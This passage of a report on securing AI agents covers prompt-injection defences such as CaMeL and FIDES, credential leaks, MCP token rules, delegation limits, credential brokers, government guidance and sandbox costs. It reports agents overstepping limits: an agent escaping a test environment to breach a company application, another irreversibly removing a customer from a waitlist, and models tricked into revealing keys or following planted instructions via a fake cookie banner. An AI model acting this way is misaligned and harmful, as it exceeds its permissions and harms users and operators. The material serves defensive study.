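The researchers report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They tested it on 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do. The protected agent completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, and 28.4% on its first attempt. The lower figure is closer to what a user would get today, because a user can't benefit from five attempts without some way to tell which one worked.

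The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as the undefended one. A version built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step. CaMeL's rigid plan needs comparatively few tokens because the planning model runs only once per attempt.

The fixed program kept out new instructions, but attackers could still choose which of its branches ran. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The vision model reported a banner, the program followed its branch for closing banners, and the click opened the attacker's website. Neither comparing the screenshot with the page's code nor asking another model for a second opinion reliably stopped this.

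Data policies would normally limit the harm, but a click alone contains little information for them to check. In a browser, ceLLMate can check the web requests instead. Desktop programs have no equivalent, so CaMeL protects an agent that uses well-defined tools much better than one that controls a mouse.

### Who uses these designs

By May 2026 hardly anyone used CaMeL. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. He added that no version of CaMeL was ready for production use.

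Microsoft has since gone furthest in adding this approach to its products. On 20 May it released FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). By mid-June, GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, had experimental support for information flow labels, and GitHub's MCP server could supply the labels.

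McKerchar's statement still largely holds despite these releases. Developers have to opt in to FIDES, which Microsoft still called experimental. In Copilot CLI, the user had to switch on a hidden setting, and the policies covered only some of the tools on GitHub's server. Claude Code's documented defaults in November 2026 still let the planning model read files and web pages directly, with a filter and a classifier to catch any resulting problems.

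The early versions also have worrying defaults. Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if its developer forgets to label it, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether to reverse it. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, although one may well contain a bug report that someone pasted from a customer's email.

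Adoption is slow partly because developers still have work to do after installing the software. To add an ordinary MCP server to Microsoft's labelling system, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write code that carries labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for it. A company with one agent and five tools could do this in a reasonable time. A developer who connects a new server every week probably won't, even though an agent with that many connections has the most to gain from the labels.

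## Agyn and the Model Context Protocol: identities and credentials for agents

CaMeL, sandboxes and permission prompts control what an agent does. None of them helps once somebody has copied the agent's key, because the thief can send requests directly to the mail service or cloud provider. The damage depends on what the key permits and how long it keeps working. Agyn, an open-source platform for running a company's agents, keeps keys away from the model. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) replace general-purpose keys with tokens that work at only one service.

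### Leaked keys that still work

The security firm GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub for credentials that developers published by accident. It counted 28.65 million new ones in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. More than 1.2 million belonged to AI services. GitGuardian also found 24,008 in MCP configuration files, probably because developers copy a sample file and type their key into the space provided.

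Commits (saved sets of code changes) that developers made with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the normal rate for public GitHub. The type of work may explain the difference, because developers often use Claude Code to start projects and connect new services, which is when keys tend to end up in files. A comparison with all of GitHub can't separate this effect from the effect of the tool itself.

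Many leaked keys also keep working for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. Deleting a key from a file leaves it in Git's history, so the owner has to revoke it (so the service stops accepting it) or rotate it (replace it and disable the old one). GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets and benefits from alarming figures, but this result is hard to exaggerate because the test only checks whether each key still works.

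Attackers now use agents to find these keys. On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who searched GitHub with ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework run by AI agents. In one case, an agent found an application's password, logged in as that application, and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service where companies store their keys, five minutes after the search began. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that this is one observed case, not an average. Still, a company that revokes keys during weekly maintenance would be too slow to stop such an attack. Alarms for failed logins wouldn't detect it either, because the password was genuine.

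METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a slower and more expensive theft in March 2026. A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written app silently switched off the login check (METR, 2026). An outsider found the site, got an agent to reveal its key for a model provider's service, and used the key for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, although the provider had given METR the credits for free.

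METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use enormous amounts of model time and often produce strange errors. The free credits also had no built-in spending limit, and METR couldn't set one for that key. But the key worked only with public models. METR controls access to unreleased models separately, and this researcher had none, so least privilege limited the damage after the login check failed. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, shortened the life of its credentials, and started reviewing apps that researchers want to make public.

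### Whose name goes in the log

Suppose Maria, an accountant, has an agent that reads invoices. If the agent uses her login, it can do everything she can, and the accounting system logs the invoices it reads under her name. If something goes wrong, an investigator can't tell from the log which of them read an invoice, and the company can't block the agent without blocking Maria too.

Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity and act on Maria's behalf with part of her access, so the log can record both names. Cowork's session token provides one benefit of this arrangement, because it can be revoked without affecting the user's login.

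Many companies instead give an agent a shared account with its own broad permissions. The log then identifies the agent but not the person who made the request. This can also create a confused deputy, because an employee who isn't allowed to see payroll data can ask for it through an agent that is.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses Maria's login | Maria read invoice 17 | Anything Maria may do |
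| Agent uses a shared account | Invoice agent read invoice 17 | Anything the account may do |
| Agent acts on Maria's behalf | Invoice agent, for Maria, read invoice 17 | Only what both Maria and the agent may do |

Some logs can already record this distinction. According to Microsoft, the identity field in Azure Key Vault's log can hold a user's identity, an application's identity, or a combination of the two. The security company Red Canary gives an example of an alert in which "Agent001" has added a new password to the template for a company's agents. The alert identifies the agent, but investigators need other records to learn whether a person told it to add the password.

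Even a log entry that names both the agent and Maria doesn't show whether she wanted the action. If she asked for a summary and the agent paid the invoice, "invoice agent, for Maria" is accurate but misleading. Surapani and colleagues therefore want every important action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three requirements. A log would at least need to link each action to the request that started it.

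### Agyn keeps the keys away from the model

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that gives each agent its own identity and starts it only when someone needs it. Suppose an employee asks a coding agent why a payment test is failing. Agyn's orchestrator, the program that starts and stops agents, looks up the agent's definition and collects the secrets its tools need. It then starts a group of containers for that conversation.

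The agent and each MCP server run in their own containers, with separate files and processes. If the agent needs code from GitHub, the orchestrator puts the GitHub token only in the GitHub server's container. The agent asks that server for a file, and the server uses the token to fetch it and returns the text. METR lost its key when a planted instruction made a model print it, but the model here can't print a token that it has never received. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reported a related weakness in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which could expose an automated workflow's secrets when it processed text from strangers.

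When the agent starts, Agyn also issues it an X.509 certificate, a signed digital document that a program can use to prove its identity. The agent presents the certificate whenever it connects to a platform service. Agyn's gateway passes the agent's identity to downstream services so they can identify which agent is making the request.

Attribute-based access rules then determine which services the agent can reach, using properties of the agent or the request instead of a list of agent names. For example, a company might allow agents labeled "engineering" to reach its code search. Agyn refuses any connection that no rule permits, in line with fail-safe defaults. It also has rules based on relationships, which let only participants access a conversation.

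After five minutes without activity, Agyn stops the containers and deletes the agent's identity, so a copied certificate no longer works. It keeps the agent's working files for the next message, including any planted instructions saved in them.

The design protects credentials from theft much better than from misuse. An agent that can't read a GitHub token can still ask the GitHub MCP server to use it. If the token permits deleting branches, a planted instruction can make the agent request a deletion. The certificate doesn't prevent this, because it works on Agyn's own network and GitHub receives only the token. Benkovich and Valkov make the certificates short-lived but don't describe a way to do the same for the tokens.

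The containers also share a loopback interface, the kind of local connection that OpenClaw trusted too readily. A compromised MCP server could probably send requests to the others unless each one checks who is calling.

Benkovich and Valkov have built Agyn and published its code, but the paper's only evaluation is a table comparing its features with those of four competing platforms, including Anthropic's and Google's. Agyn gets a tick in all seven columns, and each competitor gets fewer. The table uses the same symbol for "partial support" and "unknown", so a competitor may lack a tick only because Benkovich and Valkov couldn't find out whether it had the feature. Both are affiliated with the company that makes Agyn.

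The paper doesn't report any attacks on the platform, or measure how quickly agents start or what they cost to run. It claims, based only on the platform's design, that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. This is plausible for a token in another container, if the containers stay isolated and the tool never returns the token by mistake. The paper acknowledges that Agyn can't yet enforce a hard spending cap, which METR also lacked.

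### How MCP ties a token to one server

Agyn determines where a token is stored, while MCP's authorization rules cover how a client gets a token and where it works. The current edition of those rules, published on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the standard that PAuth was designed to go beyond. According to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, the MCP server is OAuth's "resource server" because it holds the data or tools, the agent's application is the client, and a separate authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens.

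Suppose a user connects an agent to a calendar:

1. The agent's application contacts the calendar server, which replies that it needs a token and says where to get one.
2. The application sends the user to the authorization server and specifies that the token is for the calendar server.
3. The user logs in and approves the access.
4. The authorization server issues a short-lived token that names the calendar server as its audience, the only service that should accept it.
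5. The application sends the token with each request, and the calendar server checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it.

The application also creates a one-time secret in step 2 and must present it to collect the token, a check called PKCE. If someone intercepts the user's approval on the way back, they can't exchange it for a token without that secret.

Checking a token's audience prevents a common form of the confused deputy problem. Suppose the user also connects a weather server run by an attacker, and both servers trust the same authorization server. The attacker receives a genuine token whenever the agent asks for a forecast. If the calendar server checked only whether the token was genuine, the attacker could use it to read the user's calendar. With an audience check, the calendar server rejects the token because it was issued for the weather server.

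Model Context Protocol (2025) already required the application to name the server in every token request. WorkOS says that many implementations still omit both this step and the server's audience check. If either is missing, a token may work on servers it wasn't issued for.

Servers also need their own tokens to call other services. The calendar server, for example, may have to call the Google service that stores the user's appointments. It must not forward the agent's token to that service. MCP Directory's *OAuth 2.1 for Remote MCP Servers* (2026) lists this practice, called token passthrough, among the things MCP forbids. If the calendar server forwarded the token, Google couldn't tell whether the agent or the server was calling, and might log the wrong caller. Anyone who stole the token could also call Google directly and bypass the calendar server's checks.

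With separate tokens, each request shows whose authority the caller is using, which Hardy's compiler had no way to specify.

MCP's rules don't stop the agent itself from becoming a confused deputy. If a meeting invitation contains an instruction to cancel all other meetings, the agent can send the cancellation requests with a valid token for the right server. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, adds that a scope such as "read documents" doesn't determine whether this agent should read this document now. The calendar server still has to decide whether to allow each request.

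Authorization in MCP is also optional. According to Model Context Protocol, servers that run on the user's computer should get their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Developers often keep those settings in configuration files, so the new rules do little to protect many of the keys that GitGuardian found there.

An agent may discover halfway through a long task that it needs more access. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says the 2026 edition clarifies how an application can request more scopes while keeping those it had already requested. The edition also explains how to request a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Without these features, users would have to log in repeatedly during a long task. With them, however, an agent's access can grow steadily until the task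 ends, and a stolen refresh token can outlast many ten-minute access tokens. For applications that can't store secrets safely, MCP Directory recommends replacing the refresh token with each use.

### Authority along a chain of agents

Agents often pass work to other agents. If Maria asks a coordinating agent to investigate a bug, that agent may ask a helper agent to read the code. The helper shouldn't get all of Maria's access, or even all of the coordinator's.

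Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines the helper's authority as the permissions that everyone in the chain has, leaving out any that have expired:

`authority = Maria's permissions ∩ coordinator's permissions ∩ helper's permissions`

For example, Maria may read and change 40 repositories. She allows the coordinator to read five of them, and the coordinator allows the helper to read only the payments repository. Even if the helper's account can change every repository in the company, the intersection contains only permission to read the payments repository. Tallam points out that ordinary authorization software usually considers only the most recent caller. It would let the helper do everything its account permits and ignore the limits set by Maria and the coordinator.

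Intersection would also have helped in the multi-agent attack on CaMeL, in which a notification agent emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. If the coordinator had delegated only the permission to message Julie on Slack, the email would have failed even though the notification agent followed the planted instruction.

A credential format called the macaroon makes this kind of shrinking possible without a new token from the issuer at every step. The issuer starts with a secret key, k, and uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and some text into a code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The credential grows like this:

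- The issuer computes s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier) and gives s₀ to the coordinator.
- The coordinator adds a restriction by computing s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only") and gives the helper s₁, but not s₀.
- The helper can add another restriction by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "payments repository only").

The text of each restriction is sent with the code. The service, which knows k, recomputes the chain and checks that the codes match. The helper can't remove "read only" because it would need s₀ to compute a valid code without that restriction. However, macaroons in this basic form are bearer credentials, so anyone who steals one can use it within its restrictions.

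Tallam's architecture also keeps the whole list of delegators, so a company can write rules about the delegation chain. In tests, the decision-making part of the software always narrowed permissions correctly and made each decision in less than ten microseconds. Tallam hasn't tested the full architecture with live agents and argues for its correctness without a formal proof.

Each delegation also requires a decision about how much access to pass on. If the coordinator is a language model, it may pass on all its access, either to avoid an error or because it followed instructions planted in text it read. The helper still can't exceed the coordinator's access, but it may receive far more than it needs.

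### One leaked key and one leaked token

Suppose a company has 200 private repositories and an agent that needs to read one of them. The company can give the agent a permanent key with read and write access to all 200, or a token with read access to that one repository for ten minutes. Suppose also that the agent accidentally publishes whichever credential it is given as soon as it receives it.

| | Permanent key to all repositories | Ten-minute token to read one |
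|---|---|---|
| Code the thief can copy | All 200 repositories | One repository |
| Code the thief can change | All 200 repositories | None |
| Thief finds it after five minutes | Has access until the company revokes it | Has five minutes left |
| Thief finds it the next day | Has access until the company revokes it | Can't use it |
| Nobody notices for three weeks | May have had three weeks of access | Had ten minutes at most |

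Expiry helps most against a thief who searches old code, because expired tokens no longer work. It helps less against a fast attacker, because the agent in Microsoft's case needed only five minutes and copying one repository may take seconds. The company could still lose that code, but the token's narrow scope protects the other 199 repositories.

Being able to change code can be even more damaging than being able to copy it. From 10 November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to add malicious code to tens of thousands of repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). In more than 1,800 of them, the code ran and sent the attacker more credentials. A read-only token can't start a chain like this directly, but someone holding it can read a permanent key left in the repository. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task, so temporary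 tokens have to be combined with a search for old keys.

Expiry also protects a company that forgets to rotate its credentials. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026), someone broke into 73 of Microsoft's repositories in June 2026 with credentials stolen a month earlier. Outside researchers said Microsoft had never rotated them. Microsoft confirmed only that it had temporarily removed repositories while it investigated possible malicious content.

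If a company rotates a key without knowing which programs use it, some of those programs will stop working, which probably explains why many old keys remain valid. After a theft, the company also has to look for accounts or keys that the thief created, because these may keep working after it revokes the stolen key.

A revoked token may keep working until it expires, because many services check tokens themselves instead of asking the authorization server each time. This hardly matters for a token with four minutes left, but one that lasts a month could still be used to do a lot of harm.

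According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, NIST has warned that static keys don't prove who is presenting them. NIST wants agents' credentials to be created on demand, restricted to the intended recipient, and valid only as long as necessary.

### The broker as a single point of failure

A credential broker is a service that stores long-lived keys and gives agents temporary access. It may issue a ten-minute token, or keep the key and make the request for the agent, as Claude Code's cloud version does with GitHub. Either way, a company can record, limit and revoke access in one place.

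A broker would have stopped the outsider from taking METR's key away. The theft might still have continued, because the outsider also had lasting access to the server and could have kept sending requests through the broker from there. A daily spending limit at the broker would have reduced the loss and probably prompted someone to investigate much sooner.

But the broker is a very attractive target, because anyone who controls it may be able to act as every agent it serves. Suppose 20 machines each hold a different key, and each machine has a 2% chance of a break-in during a year. The company should expect to lose 0.4 keys a year (20 × 0.02), usually one at a time. If it moves all 20 keys to a broker with the same 2% chance of a break-in, the expected loss is the same, but one break-in exposes every key. On this simple count, the company gains only if the broker is harder to break into than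 an ordinary machine. The case for a broker is much stronger if all 20 machines hold copies of the same keys, as often happens. The chance that at least one machine leaks them during the year is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, assuming the break-ins are independent.

Microsoft's system for agent identities concentrates power in a similar way. A company creates agents from a template called a blueprint, and Datadog found that anyone with a password for the blueprint can authenticate as any agent associated with it. One stolen password can therefore compromise all of those agents, even if each has a separate identity. The five-minute theft also shows the danger of storing keys together. The agent logged in with the password of an application that had access to a vault, and that was enough to start taking data from it.

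Narrow permissions can limit what an intruder does next. In an attack described by Microsoft (2026), an intruder who had taken over a user's account tried to add a password to an application's identity, to keep access even if the company closed the account. The attempt failed because the account didn't have permission, but the intruder still caused a cloud-wide breach by other means. The equivalent rule for a broker would be that an account that can request tokens should not be able to add new agents or change what they may do.

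Agyn's orchestrator is partly a broker, because it collects every agent's secrets and requests their identities. Benkovich and Valkov assume that an attacker may control the model, but don't discuss what happens if the attacker controls the orchestrator. Separate containers would offer little protection in that case, because the orchestrator decides what goes into them.

Buying a broker from a specialist moves some of this risk to another company, but that company can also leave systems exposed. WorkOS, which specialises in access control, confirmed in November 2026 that a security researcher's agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into one of its internal sales applications, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The report describes a breach of customer data in that application, not of WorkOS's login service.

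A broker can also go down without an attack, and agents that can't get new tokens soon stop working. Letting them continue without a check would violate fail-safe defaults, and leaving a spare permanent key on each machine would bring back the original problem. A company could instead run a second broker that applies the same rules, and keep an offline emergency key that requires two people's approval to use.

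A company could also divide the keys, with one broker for test systems and another for production. Each broker's own keys should be limited too, so that an attacker who takes over the test broker can't delete the production database. Separate brokers take more work to maintain. They also move away from central access management, which Sage IT notes MCP now supports through a company's identity provider. A company with two agents may do better to get short-lived tokens directly from each service, but one with hundreds probably needs brokers, because otherwise nobody will know where all the keys are.

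## The Singapore Consensus and government guidance: who enforces which control

Agyn manages an agent's identity, credentials and containers on one platform, but many companies assemble an agent from several suppliers. PocketOS, for example, used Anthropic's model, Cursor's agent and Railway's servers. In 2026 an international group of researchers and several governments published advice on securing agents, and the researchers also proposed which company should enforce each control. Their proposal is sensible, but it is voluntary and does not assign every duty to a company.

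### What the Singapore Consensus is

Singapore hosted a conference on AI safety research in May 2026, and in July Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published its result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, academics, and people from government safety institutes and civil society.

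The main report sets out research priorities, and its authors call it "not a policy document". The advice on agents is in a companion report, which has ten principles:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Permissions limited to the current task |
| Traceable identity | A link from each action to an agent and to whoever authorised it |
| Auditability | Records that let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did |
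| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria suited to the agent's autonomy |
| Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| Multi-agent stability | Protection against failures that spread between agents |
| Runtime assurance | Checks that a running agent still behaves as it did when approved |
| Interruptibility | Ways to pause, stop and reverse the agent that it can't tamper with |
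| Legibility | Explanations of the agent's decisions that people can follow |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at set points, matched to the risk |

Bengio and colleagues derived these principles by comparing companies' published practices with official frameworks, and they treat agreement between the two as a sign that a principle is sound. They call the findings exploratory. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources overlap. Staff of Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), helped to write the report, which cites IMDA's framework under more than half of the principles. Much of the other evidence comes from companies' descriptions of what they built, which don't show how well it works.

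### Least privilege, divided among three companies

Bengio and colleagues want an agent's access to change with its task, and they divide the work of limiting that access among three parties.

The agent's developer should grant permissions for each task rather than for the agent's lifetime. The developer also decides which actions are never allowed, checks access before each tool runs, and limits how often the agent can call tools, so that repeated attempts to gain more access stand out.

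The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use. It matches the agent's permissions to its task, decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and makes sure the agent doesn't run with excessive access to the host computer.

The cloud platform supplies isolated environments with restricted files and networks. The deployer can't enforce its own rules without them.

One company often fills several of these roles, so Bengio and colleagues add a rule that whoever controls the product people use must enforce isolation. If the agent's developer or the model's maker sells the agent as its own product, that company is responsible. Otherwise, the deployer and the cloud platform are responsible.

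Under this rule, Anthropic was responsible for Cowork's virtual machine, and users shouldn't have had to tighten their own settings after the disk-sharing flaw. The rule is harder to apply to OpenClaw. The project controls the product, but Bengio and colleagues say that responsibility for open-source software shifts partly to the deployer. OpenClaw's deployer is often one person with a laptop and no cloud provider to share the work. Bengio and colleagues cite Chinese government recommendations that advise deployers against giving such agents administrator privileges. A company's security team can easily follow that advice, but someone who installed OpenClaw to answer text messages may not understand it.

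### One agent, four companies

Suppose an insurer runs a customer-support agent that another company developed. The agent runs in the insurer's account on a third company's public cloud. It reads a customer's claim and books a repair visit through a scheduling tool that a fourth company hosts on its own servers.

The insurer controls the product its customers use, so the insurer and the cloud platform are responsible for isolation. The table applies the rest of the division of responsibilities to this case and adds some details that Bengio and colleagues leave open.

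| Control | Agent's developer | Insurer | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Makes it possible to limit a token to one claim | Grants access to that claim and one booking | Ties the token to the agent's environment, so a copy fails elsewhere |
| Network limits | Lists the destinations the agent needs | Approves those and no others | Blocks the rest |
| Logging | Records each tool call, its details and its result | Protects the records from tampering and sets alerts | Supplies storage the agent can't write to |
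| Shutdown | Builds a stop switch outside the agent's control | Decides when to use it | Ends the session and clears its memory |

Bengio and colleagues give duties to model developers, agent developers, deployers, cloud platforms and outside evaluators, but none to toolmakers such as the scheduling company. They list the supply of tools among the problems that still need work.

That omission affects every row. The insurer can limit the agent to one booking, but only the scheduling company can make its service refuse a second. The cloud platform can block unknown destinations, but it can't control where the scheduling company sends a customer's address afterwards. The insurer's log shows that the agent asked for a visit, but not what the tool did with the request. If the insurer stops the agent, visits already booked stay in the scheduling company's system. Bengio and colleagues make whoever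 controls the execution environment, which they say may be the deployer, the platform or both, responsible for undoing an agent's effects. Here, neither can undo the agent's effects without the scheduling company's help.

A duty can also go unassigned between two companies that each have a column. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, describes a similar support agent. The deployer adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges and grants broad access at startup. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on that initial permission. The attacker uses the access to reach customers' accounts, then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

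Somebody should have checked the permission again at each request. The developer builds that check and the insurer, as deployer, decides when the agent needs fresh authorisation, so each could reasonably believe the other had handled it. If the developer's software reuses the result of the first check, the insurer's rule never runs, however strict it is, and the traffic still looks permitted to the cloud platform. The contract between the insurer and the developer should therefore state which of them performs the check and require the other to test it.

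There is another gap when the contract ends and the insurer stops using the agent. Somebody has to revoke the scheduling token, but Bengio and colleagues leave the retirement of agents, including revoking their credentials, to future work.

### What the governments ask for

NIST's position is the least finished. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper that sets no requirements. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify agents, authorise them and audit their actions. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still lists the project as soliciting comments.

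NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived tokens that work for one service. Agents on a user's own computer should run in a hardened harness and perhaps a sandbox. The post also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a standard that requires a caller to prove it holds a private key as well as the token. This removes the main weakness of bearer credentials, because a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

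The six cyber agencies come from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published their guidance around 1 May, when CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it. It is the most detailed of the three on architecture. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and operators to refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry.

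IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the second edition of a framework Singapore launched in January, and it incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The new edition distinguishes companies that provide agent platforms from those that build systems on them, and IMDA asks organisations to agree on responsibilities with their outside suppliers. That would help the insurer, which still has to negotiate the details itself.

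| | NIST | Six cyber agencies | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Concept paper of 5 February 2026 | 30 April to 1 May 2026 | 22 January 2026; second edition 20 May, updated 5 June |
| Main architectural demands | A separate identity for each agent; short-lived, narrow tokens; confinement of local agents | A fresh permission check for every request; credentials that expire with the job; isolation; logs the agent can't write to | Limits on tools and outside systems; identity and access controls; approval checkpoints; monitoring after release |
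| Binds anyone? | No | No | No |

The agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on their guidance. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes IMDA's framework as a best-practice guide. Singapore seems to have chosen this approach deliberately. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, the country's digital minister argued for a shift from "reactive regulation" to "proactive preparation".

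Unlike the guidance, the EU AI Act is law. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 12 calls for automatic logs, and Article 14 for a way to interrupt the system and override its output. Many office and coding agents probably fall outside that class. Bengio and colleagues found no enforceable regulation that requires least privilege for agents.

### How much to allow at first, and when to ask a person

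All three governments' advisers want organisations to limit an agent's access, but they disagree about which work to give it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and widen their access in stages. IMDA sets no such limit, but asks organisations to weigh what an agent can do, whether its actions can be reversed, and how independently it works, and then to roll it out gradually. NIST wants companies to match an agent's permissions to the value of the work and their tolerance for risk.

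The insurer's claims may contain medical details, so the six agencies' rule would keep the agent away from them. But IMDA's framework would let the agent handle the claims if the insurer limited its access and monitored the results.

The agencies' rule is safer for a company that has never run an agent, but a low-risk task can still lead to high-risk actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency cited its guidance in August after what appears to be the gym-booking case from the section on OpenClaw. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, but the agent removed a customer from the waiting list and couldn't restore them.

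The six agencies also rely most heavily on human approval. They want a person to approve every high-impact action, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is required. Their examples include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. Requiring approval to delete critical records makes sense because such deletions are rare and hard to undo, but requiring it to send data out could interrupt someone every time the agent opens a web page.

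NIST's bloggers warn that too many requests cause approval fatigue, and compare this to an attack in which thieves send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. IMDA calls continuous oversight of every agent impractical at scale. It recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether reviewers are still paying attention. Bengio and colleagues would relax approval the most, by letting an agent with a good record work with fewer approvals and by accepting review in batches or with the help of another AI system.

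Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code's prompts supports what NIST and IMDA say about frequent approval requests, but it doesn't show that approval is useless when reserved for a few important decisions. A good record is a poor reason to remove the last check on an irreversible action, because an agent that has correctly deleted 200 test databases may still delete the wrong one next time.

### Old principles, few tests

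A critic could object that all this advice repeats principles from the 1970s and gives nobody a way to check whether a company follows them. NIST's bloggers largely concede that the principles are old, describing shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access as problems that have troubled identity systems for decades. A reader promoting a rival approach replied under the post that "You do not fix that with guidance" and argued for making the safe method the easiest one. The reader had a commercial interest, but OpenClaw's optional sandbox and Railway's easily created broad token both support the argument.

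The second half of the objection is stronger. The six agencies make more than 100 recommendations but set no threshold for meeting any of them, and they let each organisation decide which actions count as high-impact. Two companies could therefore give their agents very different powers and both claim to follow the guidance.

Bengio and colleagues' partial reply is that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so it is worth repeating old advice to people who haven't followed it. PocketOS's broad token is a good example. But they say companies also need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt good practice. They suggest that insurance and legal liability could help, although insurers still lack mature methods for pricing an agent's failures.

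Some of the recommendations are specific enough to test. An auditor could:

- use the agent's own account to try to change its log
- present a key that isn't in the registry
- withdraw a permission halfway through a task and see whether the next request fails
- try a credential again after its job has ended

Each test gives a clear answer. To measure human oversight, IMDA also proposes tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves a complicated payment in half a second probably hasn't read it. The overrule rate is harder to interpret, because a low rate may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent behaves well. A company could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

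The agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", partly because small changes in wording can change the results. This is a serious problem for predicting what a model will do, but it matters less for the four tests above, which check ordinary software outside the model. However, those tests can't show that the company chose the right permissions, because an agent allowed to pay any supplier any amount could pass all four.

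## What the controls cost in development speed

An insurer that followed the advice in the previous section would face four drawbacks. Its engineers would spend time setting up and maintaining the controls. The agent would stop more often to ask for permission. Each action would take longer and use more computing power, and some tasks would become impossible. It helps to consider these drawbacks separately because fixing one may not fix another. A faster computer, for example, would not reduce the number of permission prompts.

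### What each cost amounts to

Setup time varies widely. Claude Code's sandbox takes a single command to turn on, while *Agentics*, an essay by one practitioner, estimates that building an isolated service to run Claude Code in the background takes a month. Approvals need almost no setup, which probably explains why so many products start with them. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability, but it doesn't say how many hours this takes. Measured figures for upkeep seem very scarce.

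Interruptions are easier to count. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, and Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

Researchers have studied delay in the most detail. A light sandbox adds little. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, running code in a separate process added 25 to 40 milliseconds per call. A container takes longer because it has to load an image and prepare its own file system. *SpecBox* (2026) reports delays of seconds for this, and these add up if the platform starts a new sandbox for every tool call.

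Whether this matters depends on how long the tools take. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of Claude and Codex coding agents, found an average of 16.8 seconds per tool call. At that average, 100 calls would take 28 minutes. The light sandbox would add at most four seconds, and a container that took one second to start for each call would add 100 seconds, or about 6%. Call times were very uneven, though. Among Claude's calls, 70% finished in under a second and together took less than 1% of the tool time, while the 4.9% that ran for more than a minute took 92%. A one-second delay would therefore at least double the length of most calls but add little to the total.

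Start-up time matters more for short tasks. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time, about as long as the model's reasoning. Isolation accounts for only part of that, because the figure includes starting the agent program.

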